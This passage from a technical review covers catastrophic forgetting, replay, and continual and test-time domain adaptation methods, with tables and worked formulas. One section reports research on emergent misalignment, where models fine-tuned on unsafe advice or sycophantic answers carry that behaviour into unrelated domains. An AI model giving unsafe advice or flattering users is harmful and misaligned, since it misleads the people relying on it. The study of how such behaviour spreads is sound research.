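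The task was also easy to learn without changing the model much, because the original model already labeled 77% of headlines correctly. By the argument above, it could have become accurate with a small KL divergence, but Ashkboos and colleagues did not report that divergence. When they also trained on the larger model's written reasoning, the model classified headlines less well than when trained on labels alone, and its general scores changed little.

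### Replaying pretraining data

*Replay* means mixing data from earlier training into the new data to help the model retain its old skills. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, included a pretraining term in its loss for this purpose. Kotha and Liang argue in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) that replay can also improve performance on the new task.

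In the eight-domain experiment, Yao and colleagues added replay to LoRA by keeping 16 text sequences from each domain the model had already been tuned on and training on them at every fourth step. They did not replay any pretraining data.

| Method | Domain just learned | Earlier domains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| LoRA, rank 8, with replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |
| GAIN-FFN | −17.3% | −13.4% |

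LoRA with replay and GAIN-FFN have been described as essentially tied, but this is true only on earlier domains. On new domains, LoRA with replay improved performance by five points more. Where developers may store old data, replaying a small sample of it was the better remedy in this comparison. GAIN-FFN remains useful where privacy rules or licences forbid storing it.

### Overtraining and gradual transitions

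*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Springer and colleagues, reports that longer pretraining can improve a model yet make it worse after fine-tuning, which they call *catastrophic overtraining*. They attribute this to the model's parameters becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that an update of the same size does more damage. In their analysis, the problem is worst when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are badly aligned, and may then be inevitable even if fine-tuning penalizes changes to the model.

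Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, suspect that the sudden switch between the two kinds of data is partly to blame. Early updates can damage useful features before the model has learned which ones the new task needs, a concern close to the feature distortion described earlier. They replace the switch with a gradual transition:

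$$L_k=(1-\alpha_k)\,L_{\text{pretraining}}+\alpha_k\,L_{\text{target}},\qquad \alpha_k=\min(k/\tau,\,1)$$

Here $k$ is the training step and $\tau$ is the length of the transition. With $\tau=1000$, the weight on the pretraining loss is 75% at step 250 and reaches zero at step 1,000. Unlike weight averaging, this schedule changes the path training takes.

They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining to follow instructions. With ordinary fine-tuning, results got worse for checkpoints with more pretraining, as Springer and colleagues had found. With loss smoothing, results stayed level or improved as pretraining increased, and the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the best result on one of the two instruction datasets. Overtraining therefore did not make the decline inevitable in this case. Constant replay of pretraining data also helped, so the language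 experiments support mixing in old data more clearly than phasing it out.

Patil and colleagues separated these two ideas better in an experiment with images, where they adapted an ImageNet model to the styles of DomainNet. Replay and smoothing both preserved more ImageNet accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning and slightly improved accuracy on the new style. When both used ImageNet data for the same part of training, smoothing adapted better to the new style. Using ImageNet data for only the first 5% to 25% of training prevented much of the forgetting. Both methods require pretraining data or a substitute, which users of many released models don't have.

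### Behaviour that spreads beyond the tuned domain

Narrow training can erode skills that a model already had, and it can also produce new behaviour in domains absent from the training data. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, a phenomenon researchers call *emergent misalignment*. This generalization can also be useful, as when training on true statements makes a model more accurate on new topics.

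Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five language models on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then asked ordinary questions about other subjects, such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. Another language model judged what share of the answers was unsafe. They repeated the experiment using legal or medical answers that showed *sycophancy* (excessive flattery or agreement). Because the fine-tuning data does not cover the new subjects, these tests reveal more about untuned domains than general benchmarks do.

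The rates of unsafe answers in the tuned domain and in another domain lay close to a straight line on the probit scale, which Miller and colleagues used for accuracy. For medicine and home repairs, the line explained 97% of the variation across models and settings. Each pair of domains had its own line, which different models largely shared. When the researchers fitted the line to all models but one and used it to predict the remaining model, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, so predictions for a new model can be quite inaccurate.

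Low-rank adaptation and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, barely changed the slope of these lines. For one Qwen model, the slope varied by at most 0.13 in either case. A gentler setting reduced unsafe advice about home repairs mainly because the model had also learned less unsafe medical advice. If a developer wants the trained behaviour in only one domain, these methods offer no way to confine it there.

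The choice of layers had a larger effect. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medicine to home repairs, while training only the last three gave 0.37. Suppose in both cases 10% of answers about home repairs are unsafe when 50% of medical answers are. If the medical rate then rises to 90%, the rate for home repairs rises to 32% with the steeper slope and 21% with the flatter one. Training the last three layers gave a flatter slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice.

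Mukherjee and colleagues do not know why the layer matters. When they induced unsafe answers by altering a model's internal activations instead of its weights, the effect was strongest in the middle layers and the slope did not fall with depth. The choice of layers also did not help with sycophancy, since models became about as sycophantic in other domains as in the training domain whichever layers they trained.

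## Models that keep adapting after deployment

Most of the experiments so far adapt a model once. A deployed model may have to adapt many times, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner or winter changes the scenes a camera records, and the new images are usually unlabeled. Each adaptation starts from the weights the last one produced, so damage from one step can carry over to the next.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) study a simple version of this problem in *Deja Vu*. They train a model on one labelled source domain, then adapt it in turn to a series of unlabelled domains with the same classes. They let the model keep a small number of old images (200 in their experiments) but not the old datasets.

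### Three scores for one sequence

Number the source domain 0 and the later domains 1 to $T$, and let $a_{s,t}$ be the accuracy on domain $t$ after the model has trained on domain $s$. Liu and colleagues compute three scores from these accuracies:

$$\mathrm{TDA}_t=a_{t,t}\qquad \mathrm{TDG}_t=\frac1t\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}a_{s,t}\qquad \mathrm{FA}_t=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}a_{s,t}$$

*Target domain adaptation* (TDA) is accuracy on a domain right after the model adapts to it. *Target domain generalization* (TDG) is average accuracy on a domain before the model adapts to it. *Forgetting alleviation* (FA) is average accuracy on a domain after the model moves on to others. The example below uses invented figures for a model that moves from hospital A, the source, to hospitals B and C.

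| After training on | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 66% | 58% |
| B | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| C | 80% | 76% | 82% |

TDA is the average of the diagonal, (92 + 84 + 82)/3 = 86%. TDG uses the cells above the diagonal, where hospital B scores 66% and hospital C scores (58 + 62)/2 = 60%, for an average of 63%. FA uses the cells below the diagonal, where hospital A scores (86 + 80)/2 = 83% and hospital B scores 76%, for an average of 79.5%.

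Despite its name, FA is a level of accuracy, so a model can have a high FA and still have forgotten a lot. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines forgetting as the change in accuracy on a domain from just after the model learns it to the end of the sequence. Here accuracy falls by 12 points at A and 8 at B, an average of 10.

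TDG has a similar limitation. Adapting to B raised accuracy at C from 58% to 62%, but the average of 60% doesn't show the improvement. TDG also includes the source model's accuracy before any adaptation. In a sequence of four domains, that accuracy makes up all of the first target's score, half of the second's and a third of the last's, or 61% of the total weight. Better training on the source domain can therefore raise TDG considerably even if adaptation works no better.

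### RaTP and the unfamiliar period

Liu and colleagues call the time before and during adaptation to a new domain the *unfamiliar period*. One of their examples is a model that analyses lung scans when a new variant of the coronavirus appears. Doctors need accurate results early, but the model has hardly any scans to adapt to. Their method, RaTP, aims to improve accuracy in this period without losing much accuracy afterwards.

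RaTP trains on both original images and altered copies. To make a copy, it passes an image through several tiny networks with random weights and mixes their outputs with the original in random proportions. The networks need no training, and RaTP draws new weights for every batch. In the unlabelled domains, it alters only images that the model classifies with at least 80% confidence, because an incorrect label would spread to the copies.

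The model has to supply its own labels, or *pseudo-labels*, for each new domain. RaTP produces them in three steps:

1. For each class, take the images to which the model gives the highest probability of that class, about half of all images in total, and average their features to find the centre of the class.
2. Select the images whose features lie closest to these centres, again about half of the total.
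3. Label every image according to its nearest neighbours among the selected images.

The model then trains on these labels. One part of the loss pulls an image's features towards the output weights for its class, both in the current model and in the stored model from the previous domain. Another part keeps the current model's predictions close to those of the stored model.

Liu and colleagues compared RaTP with twelve other methods on PACS, a dataset of pictures of seven classes in four styles. The table shows the three scores, in percent, for two orders of the styles. "Best adapter" is the method with the highest TDA in each order, and it differs between the two.

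| Order of domains | Method | TDA | TDG | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | Best adapter | 86.0 | 55.4 | 45.4 |
| | RaTP | 82.3 | 62.6 | 86.2 |
| Sketches, cartoons, art, photographs | Best adapter | 91.8 | 53.7 | 86.3 |
| | RaTP | 89.7 | 73.8 | 87.5 |

RaTP scored 2 to 4 points lower right after adaptation and 7 to 20 points higher before it. The best adapter in the first order forgot much of what it had learned, but the best adapter in the second order kept most of it. A method that adapts well therefore doesn't necessarily forget, and results from a single order can mislead.

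### Two models instead of one

Cho and colleagues expect a conflict between fitting the current domain and preparing for the next, so their method, CoDAG, keeps a separate model for each purpose. The *generalization model* first trains on the source domain, using RaTP's way of altering images. When a new domain arrives, CoDAG proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the generalization model's weights into the *adaptation model*.
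2. Freeze the adaptation model's last layer and train its feature extractor on the new images, using pseudo-labels and a penalty from an earlier method called SHOT.
3. Use the adaptation model to label the new images.
4. Train the generalization model on altered copies of these images with those labels, together with 200 stored images from earlier domains and a penalty for changing its previous predictions.

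The adaptation model supplies labels to the generalization model, which supplies the starting weights for the next adaptation. Cho and colleagues compared CoDAG with other methods over ten different orderings of the domains. For DomainNet, they used only the ten classes with the most images. SHOT++ adapts to a whole unlabelled domain at a time, while Tent, described below, updates a small part of the model as data arrive. The table lists TDA first, then TDG.

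| Method | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| SHOT++ | 84.4% / 56.0% | 66.9% / 48.1% |
| Tent | 78.7% / 65.8% | 53.6% / 47.7% |
| RaTP | 84.7% / 70.6% | 65.4% / 55.2% |
| CoDAG | 87.6% / 72.2% | 71.0% / 56.2% |

On PACS, SHOT++ scored almost six points higher than Tent on adaptation but almost ten points lower on domains it had not yet reached. A method that adapts well can therefore be one of the weakest on unseen domains. But on DomainNet, SHOT++ beat Tent on both measures, and CoDAG had the highest scores on both datasets. So most of these methods fell short of the best possible combination of adaptation and robustness, and their scores can't be used to tell how much of the conflict between the two is unavoidable.

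The comparison also mixes the effects of adaptation with those of source training. RaTP and CoDAG train on altered images from the start, which may improve the source model. That model accounts for 61% of the weight in TDG on PACS, so part of their lead may have existed before adaptation.

Another experiment by Cho and colleagues gives more direct evidence about how the two goals interact. They ran CoDAG on PACS twice and changed only the starting weights of the adaptation model:

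| Starting weights for each adaptation | TDA | TDG | FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous adaptation model | 83.8% | 71.7% | 86.6% |
| Previous generalization model | 87.6% | 72.2% | 88.8% |

Starting from the generalization model, whose weights were meant for unseen domains, raised accuracy in the target domain by 3.8 points compared with starting from weights already fitted to another domain. Robustness and adaptation helped each other here, although they often appeared to conflict in the table of methods.

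Wrong pseudo-labels also hurt accuracy outside the target domain. In a test with pairs of PACS styles and no stored images, Cho and colleagues added a training method that reduces the influence of labels likely to be wrong. Average accuracy on the two unseen styles rose from 73.0% to 74.9%, and accuracy on the source style rose from 89.9% to 91.5%. The gain was largest when the model moved from art to sketches, exceeding six points on both measures. Better labels would have prevented this part of the loss, so a conflict between the domains did not cause it.

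CoDAG's TDA comes from its adaptation model, while its TDG and FA come from its generalization model. The 87.6% and 72.2% on PACS therefore belong to different sets of weights, and they do not show that one model can both adapt and generalize. A hospital could still use the adaptation model for its current scanner and the generalization model whenever a new scanner arrives, but it would have to store two models and notice when the domain has changed.

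In each target domain, both papers also test the model on the same images it adapted to. The model never sees the labels of these images, but TDA's reported accuracy may still be higher than its accuracy on new images from that domain.

### Labels do not remove the problem

Missing labels are only part of the difficulty. In *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the model gets correct labels throughout, but it learns different classes at each stage, and each stage uses data from a single domain. After the last stage, it has to recognize every class in every domain. For example, a model might learn the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers and 2 and 3 from handwriting, then have to read a handwritten 0.

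Most of the existing methods Yan and colleagues tested did much worse at recognizing a class outside the domain where they had learned it. RanPAC, which classifies images using detailed statistics of a pretrained model's features, was the most extreme case. On four collections of digits, it recognized 89.3% of digits from the collection where it had learned them, but only 1.4% of the same digits from the other collections.

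Random guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time, so RanPAC's errors must be systematic, probably because it learned to use an image's style as a clue to its class. If all the house numbers in training were 0 or 1, a house-number style is strong evidence against 2, which is misleading in the final test.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. It used objects recorded in eleven settings that differ in lighting and background. The model learned ten groups of objects, each in a different setting, and never trained in the eleventh. The table shows accuracy in three situations.

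| Method | Setting where it learned the object | Settings where it learned other objects | Setting it never trained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 100.0% | 52.3% | 69.7% |
| L2P | 78.2% | 53.0% | 53.4% |
| SLCA | 98.9% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

RanPAC did better in a completely new setting than in familiar ones where it had learned other objects. Familiar backgrounds seem to have biased its predictions toward those other objects, without a strong bias toward any object in the new setting. The new setting was probably not just easier, because the other two methods did about equally well in both.

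SLCA, which fine-tunes the whole model at a low learning rate, did much better outside the training domains than most of the more elaborate methods. Yan and colleagues improved it further by combining stored features of each class with features of other domains and retraining the output layer on the combined features. On the digits, this raised accuracy from 83.1% to 87.9% in the collection where the model had learned the digit, and from 41.4% to 52.9% in the other collections. SLCA's accuracy in the training domains therefore did not depend on its weakness elsewhere.

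### Adapting by becoming more confident

RaTP and CoDAG collect many images from a domain before training on them. When a car drives out of a tunnel, there isn't time to wait for that many images, so its model needs test-time adaptation, which updates the model after each batch of inputs.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, do this by making the model more confident. They measure uncertainty by the *entropy* of the predicted probabilities:

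$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for a 50:50 prediction, 0.33 for 90:10 and 0 for complete certainty. In tests on images with artificial corruptions, such as blur or noise, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, so confidence can partly substitute for the missing labels.

Tent changes only the *normalization layers*, which keep the signals inside a network on a common scale. Such a layer turns a signal $x$ into

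$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the signal. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. Replace the source domain's $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with those of the new batch.
2. Predict the labels.
3. Adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The next batch is the first to benefit.

The parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ make up less than 1% of the model. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the original model had an error rate of 67.2%. Updating only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ lowered this to 42.6%, and the full method lowered it to 37.3%. Most of the improvement came from updating $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which does not involve training on the model's own predictions.

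### How errors accumulate

Lowering entropy strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. With two classes, let $z$ be the log-odds of the first class, so that its probability is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p)$$

A step that lowers the entropy therefore increases $z$ if $z$ is positive and decreases it if $z$ is negative. The formula does not include the correct label, so if the model gives the first class a probability of 62%, the step will raise that probability even if the image belongs to the second class.

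Adapting a deployed model using its own predictions works as long as most of its confident answers are right. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues moved a model from house numbers to handwritten digits, their method, Tent, lowered its error rate from 18.2% to 8.2%. When they moved a model from handwritten digits to house numbers, it was wrong on 71.3% of images before adaptation, and Tent raised its error rate to 79.8%. Methods that also trained on labelled source data brought the error rate there below 50%.

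Mistakes can also build up over time, because the model learns from its own predictions, including the wrong ones. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) used Tent to adapt a model to corrupted CIFAR-100 images, one type of corruption after another, without resetting it. The model's error rate was 37.2% on the first type and 90.4% on the fifteenth, compared with 41.2% on the fifteenth for a model that had never adapted.

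Slower changes did not prevent this. When corruptions in a CIFAR-10 test grew stronger and weaker gradually, Tent's error rate averaged 30.7%, compared with 24.8% without adaptation and 13.7% with new statistics alone.

A driving experiment in the same paper shows the forgetting more directly because it repeats the same conditions. A model trained on clear-weather streets processed images of fog, night, rain and snow, and went through this cycle ten times. The scores measure how well it labelled every pixel, as in the earlier driving experiments.

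| Method | Fog, round 1 | Fog, round 10 | Night, round 1 | Night, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1 | 69.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Tent | 69.0 | 61.8 | 40.2 | 29.8 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 | 70.8 | 41.2 | 41.0 |

By the tenth round, Tent had become worse in fog than a model that never adapted, even though it had already processed the fog images nine times. The test put Tent at a disadvantage because this network has few normalization layers of the type Tent was designed for. CoTTA, the paper's own method, stayed stable, but its lead over the unadapted model did not grow over the rounds.

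### Resetting and slow-moving teachers

The simplest remedy is to restore the model's original weights whenever a new domain begins. On the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10, this lowered Tent's average error rate from 20.7% to 18.6%. But it requires knowing when the domain changes, and it discards anything useful the model has learned while adapting.

CoTTA avoids both requirements by combining three changes:

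- A moving-average teacher, like those used in fine-tuning, provides the pseudo-labels.
- If the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher labels 32 randomly altered copies of it and averages the results.
- At each step, every weight has a 1% chance of returning to its original value.

After 100 steps of such random restoration, about 63% of the weights have returned to their original value at least once. This keeps the model close to its starting point, so Wang, Fink and colleagues can safely train all of its weights rather than just the normalization layers.

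On CIFAR-10, the teacher alone lowered the average error rate from Tent's 20.7% to 18.3%. Adding averaging over altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding restoration lowered it to 16.2%. Restoration mattered most for the later corruptions, after errors had built up. The table compares average error rates on three datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 46.4% | 82.4% |
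| New statistics only | 20.4% | 35.4% | 72.1% |
| Tent without resets | 20.7% | 60.9% | 66.5% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 32.5% | 63.0% |

On ImageNet, Tent still beat updating the normalization statistics alone after fifteen corruptions, so errors don't always accumulate fast enough to cancel the gains. On CIFAR-100, Tent did worse than the unadapted model.

### Selective updates

A model can also avoid learning from its least reliable predictions. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that updating on images with very high entropy can make a model worse. Their method, EATA, gives an image with entropy $E$ the weight

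$$S=\begin{cases}e^{E_0-E} & \text{if } E<E_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $E_0$ is a fixed threshold. If $E_0=1$, an image with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, an image with 0.9 gets 1.11, and an image with 1.2 has no effect. EATA also skips images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, mainly to save computation. The filter cannot catch confident mistakes, which have low entropy and so receive the largest weights.

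Niu and colleagues also found that adapted models were consistently less accurate on images from the original distribution than they had been before adaptation. This matters because a deployed model often receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. EATA therefore penalizes changes to weights that are important for the source domain, much as the weighted LoRA penalty does for language models.

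EATA needs a few images from the original distribution to find out which weights matter. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), which extends the method, says that the model labels these images itself and that the calculation is done only once, before adaptation. *RDumb* (2023), a critique of progress in this field, objects that the official code uses clean ImageNet images for this step, although such a method should have no access to the training distribution. The objection matters less to developers who can ship a few source images with the model.

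In Cho and colleagues' experiments, EATA beat Tent on DomainNet by almost nine points after adaptation and by more than four before it. On PACS, EATA was 1.6 points better after adaptation but 1.7 points worse before it. Selective updates thus reduced damage on one dataset but did not consistently improve accuracy on unseen domains.

Many later methods keep Tent's objective and change which samples the model learns from. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes one that adapts on a stable memory of past samples. It also describes another that estimates the adapted model's accuracy by checking whether its predictions change when parts of the network are randomly switched off. A developer could use this estimate to notice accumulating errors before anyone has labelled the new data.

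### Deciding when to adapt

If every update has a drawback or a risk, a model should adapt only when its domain has changed. In *When to Adapt*, Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such changes and tested it on image sequences like those a robot sees as it moves between rooms and streets. As in the driving experiments, the task is to label every pixel.

One system adapts without training during use, by drawing on a library of 1,626 small LoRA adapters, each trained in advance for one environment, such as an office or a foggy street. It finds the adapters whose training images most resemble the robot's current view and adds a blend of those adapters to the model. An earlier system, SemLA, repeats this for every frame, which takes about half a second each time on the robot's computer.

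The detector monitors three signals:

- *Visual change* compares the current view with a running average of earlier ones.
- *Adapter mismatch* measures how much further the recent views lie from the loaded adapters than they did just after loading.
- *Semantic drift* measures whether the types of object in the model's predictions have changed.

After a sudden visual change, the detector requires one of the other two signals to confirm it. Without a visual change, it requires both. This prevents the system from adapting just because a person walks up to the camera.

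Antonazzi and colleagues tested 50 sequences of 16 environments. For each environment, they removed the adapter trained on it, so the system could use only adapters trained on other environments.

| When the system adapts | Average score | Adaptations per environment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 38.6 | 0 |
| When prediction entropy changes | 38.4 | 0.3 |
| When average features change | 41.8 | 0.5 |
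| Every 120 frames | 43.9 | 4.3 |
| When the three signals call for it | 44.8 | 3.9 |
| Every frame | 46.2 | 518 |

The three signals preserved about four fifths of the benefit of constant adaptation with less than 1% of the updates. A fixed schedule without a detector scored only 0.9 points less, but Antonazzi and colleagues chose its interval of 120 frames to match the number of updates their detector made. A developer would not know the right interval in advance.

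Entropy was a poor trigger for updates, even though Tent uses it successfully as an objective. It triggered a few at the start of a sequence and then almost none. Antonazzi and colleagues explain that the model does not become more confident over time, because it never trains on the new data, and that a single peak in entropy can then block later updates.

In this system, frequent adaptation took more time but did not reduce accuracy, because mistakes in one blend of adapters don't carry over to the next. The experiment shows that a detector can save computation. It doesn't test whether a detector would protect a method like Tent, where unnecessary updates can do lasting damage. Other detectors, which compare the predictions of a teacher and a student, come closer to that case, but they need a second model or several passes over each image, which is too slow for many robots.

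A detector may also need adjusting to a new domain. Antonazzi and colleagues had to lower their threshold for adapter mismatch from 2.0 to 1.5 when they tested their detector on a recording from their university campus, made with a different camera. The new images were so far from every adapter, even one that had just been loaded, that the detector would never have signalled a mismatch at the original threshold.

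## Keeping shared and domain-specific knowledge apart

Most methods in the previous section change weights that serve every domain, so one bad update can do damage everywhere. Another approach keeps fixed whatever works in all domains and relearns only the part that changes. For example, colour misleads a classifier of coloured digits only because the classifier uses it the same way in every domain. In domains where colour predicts the label correctly 90% or 10% of the time, the best rule for each domain would raise accuracy from 75%, using shape alone, to 90%.

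### Stable Feature Boosting

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), a method that uses unlabelled data to relearn the role of unstable features. During training, a network learns two groups of features. One penalty (IRM's, in the main experiments) pushes the first group to be stable, and another pushes the two groups to be independent given the label. The stable features get a single classifier for all domains, and the unstable features get a separate one for each domain. The developer then calibrates the stable classifier so that predictions it makes with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time.

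In a new domain, SFB leaves the stable classifier alone and does the following:

1. Use the stable classifier's probabilities as pseudo-labels for a batch of unlabelled images.
2. Train a new classifier to predict these pseudo-labels from the unstable features only.
3. Correct the new classifier for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
4. Combine its predictions with those of the stable classifier.

Step 2 has to leave out the stable features. They already predict the pseudo-labels perfectly, so a classifier given both groups of features could ignore colour.

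For step 3, suppose we draw each pseudo-label $\hat Y$ at random with the stable classifier's probability. Let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the chances that it is right when the true label is 0 and 1. If $U$ stands for the unstable features, the correction is

$$P(Y=1\mid U)=\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

SFB can estimate $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ without labels, because a calibrated classifier's probabilities show how often it is wrong. Step 4 adds the two predictions on the log-odds scale, where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $S$ stands for the stable features:

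$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid S,U)=\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid S)+\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid U)-\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y=1)$$

The last term is there because both predictions already include the overall frequency of label 1, which should count only once.

In the domain where colour is right 10% of the time, only 10% of red images have label 1. Shape gives every image a 75% or 25% probability of label 1, so a pseudo-label drawn from that probability is right with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$. Because many pseudo-labels are wrong, the classifier in step 2 learns that red images have label 1 with probability $0.1\times0.625+0.9\times0.375=40\%$. The correction gives $(0.4+0.625-1)/0.25=0.1$, the true value.

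For a red image whose shape suggests label 1, the log-odds are 1.10 from shape and −2.20 from colour, which add up to −1.10, or a 25% probability of label 1. SFB therefore predicts 0, which is the best prediction for such images. With the uncorrected colour estimate of 40%, the sum would be 0.69 and the prediction would be 1. Colour could then never change the prediction made from shape, so accuracy would stay at 75% instead of rising to 90%.

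### Conditions, and a case where they fail

SFB provably reaches the best possible classifier for the new domain, given enough unlabelled data and a classifier in step 2 that learns the pseudo-labels well, under three conditions:

- *Stable*: the relation between $S$ and the label is the same in the new domain as in training.
- *Complementary*: within a domain, $S$ and $U$ are independent once the label is known.
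- *Informative*: $S$ carries some information about the label in the new domain.

Complementarity allows a weak teacher to train a better student. Among digits with the same true label, the pseudo-labels are wrong equally often for red and green images. Their errors therefore weaken the apparent link between colour and label by a known amount, and step 3 corrects for this. Any teacher better than chance is good enough in principle, but a weak one requires far more data. If shape gave the right label only 55% of the time, the divisor in step 3 would be 0.01, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the student's estimate would become one of 10 points.

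The paper uses two coin flips, $S$ and $U$, to show why complementarity matters. Consider two possible rules: the label is 1 exactly when both coins show 1, or exactly when $S$ shows 1 and $U$ shows 0. Under both rules, the label is 1 half the time when $S=1$ and never when $S=0$, and the unlabelled data look identical. No method can learn how to use $U$ from this information, because $U=1$ makes label 1 possible under the first rule and impossible under the second. Informativeness is also necessary, because if $S$ is unrelated to the label, the label could equal $U$ or be another coin flip, and the unlabelled data would look the same.

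### Experiments with SFB

The table shows accuracy on coloured digits for test domains that differ in how often colour predicts the correct label. "Self-trained" means the whole network continued training on its own pseudo-labels in the test domain.

| Method | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 70.6 | 52.5 | 34.7 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary, self-trained | 90.0 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 30.1 | 9.9 |
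| IRM | 70.3 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| IRM, self-trained | 89.4 | 68.7 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 87.2 |
| SFB | 90.5 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 88.7 |
| Best possible | 90 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 90 |

SFB comes close to the best possible score both where colour is usually right and where it is usually wrong, which no fixed model that judges one image at a time can do. Self-training made the ordinary model worse where colour was usually wrong, because its pseudo-labels came from colour. Self-training improved IRM in both cases but lowered its score by six points where colour was uninformative, while SFB lost less than one point there.

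At 10%, SFB scored 70.6% before adaptation. Adapting without correction or calibration raised this to 78.0%, and adding both raised it to 84.9%. Repeating the procedure with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels brought it to 88.7%, about the same as adapting with true labels (89.0%). But the researchers chose the training settings for all methods by oracle selection, using labelled test-domain data.

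Complementarity seems to be sufficient but not strictly necessary for adaptation to help. On synthetic data that violated it, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. On PACS, where it is unknown whether complementarity holds, adaptation added two to three points in each of the four styles. The adapted model averaged 81.2%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary training. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, SFB reached 90.3% and ordinary training 90.2%. IRM also scored 90.2%, so avoiding unstable features brought no benefit on this dataset.

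*Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) applies the same steps to networks that classify graphs.

### Relearning the last layer with labels

A developer with a few labelled target examples can learn the role of unstable features directly. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, write the scores for domain $e$ as

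$$f^e(x)=g(x)+M^e h(x)$$

where $g$ is a stable predictor, $h$ holds the unstable features and the matrix $M^e$ sets their role in that domain. Their method, ACTIR, learns $g$ and $h$ from several domains. In a new domain it then adjusts only a linear layer, which takes few examples. They tested it on a version of the coloured digits with colour right 10% of the time in the test domain. MAML, in the table, is an earlier method that trains a model to adapt quickly.

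| Method | Before adaptation | After 10 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| IRM | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| MAML | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| ACTIR | 70.3% | 85.3% |

IRM gained almost nothing from adaptation, presumably because its features had largely discarded colour, which left the last layer nothing to relearn. MAML adapted well but started far below chance, while ACTIR did well both before and after adaptation.

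ACTIR assumes that the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The synthetic data that violated complementarity also violated this assumption, and ACTIR scored only 43.5% on it. ACTIR's advantage over ordinary training on Camelyon17 (77.7% compared with 70.8%) is doubtful, because ordinary training reached about 90% in the SFB experiments with a lower learning rate and earlier stopping.

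Ordinary training may already produce good enough features. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) trained networks on the source domains of several DomainBed datasets, froze the features, and retrained the last layer on labelled data from all domains, including the target. On other images from the target, this scored 10 to 15 points higher than the best methods that used no target data. It usually came close to training the whole network on all domains, though it fell about five points short in a few cases. The procedure did not work reliably on pretrained features that had not been fine-tuned on the source domains.

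In the new domain, therefore, these networks mainly lacked the right weights for features they already had. Relearning only the last layer is thus a reasonable default for developers who can label some local data. However, the experiment does not show how few labels are enough. It used far more than ten, and ordinary training failed to adapt with ten in Jiang and Veitch's test.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also propose a method for when there are no target labels, called DARE. It standardizes each domain's features before fitting one shared classifier:

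$$x'=\Sigma_e^{-1/2}(x-\mu_e)$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features in domain $e$. If one hospital's scanner doubles the spread of a feature, this step halves it again. For an unseen domain, DARE uses the average of the training domains' adjustments and constrains the classifier so that a domain's mean doesn't affect its predictions. On Office-Home, accuracy averaged 69.2%, compared with 66.0% for an ordinary classifier on the same features. On VLCS there was no gain (77.7% and 77.9%).

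### One module per domain

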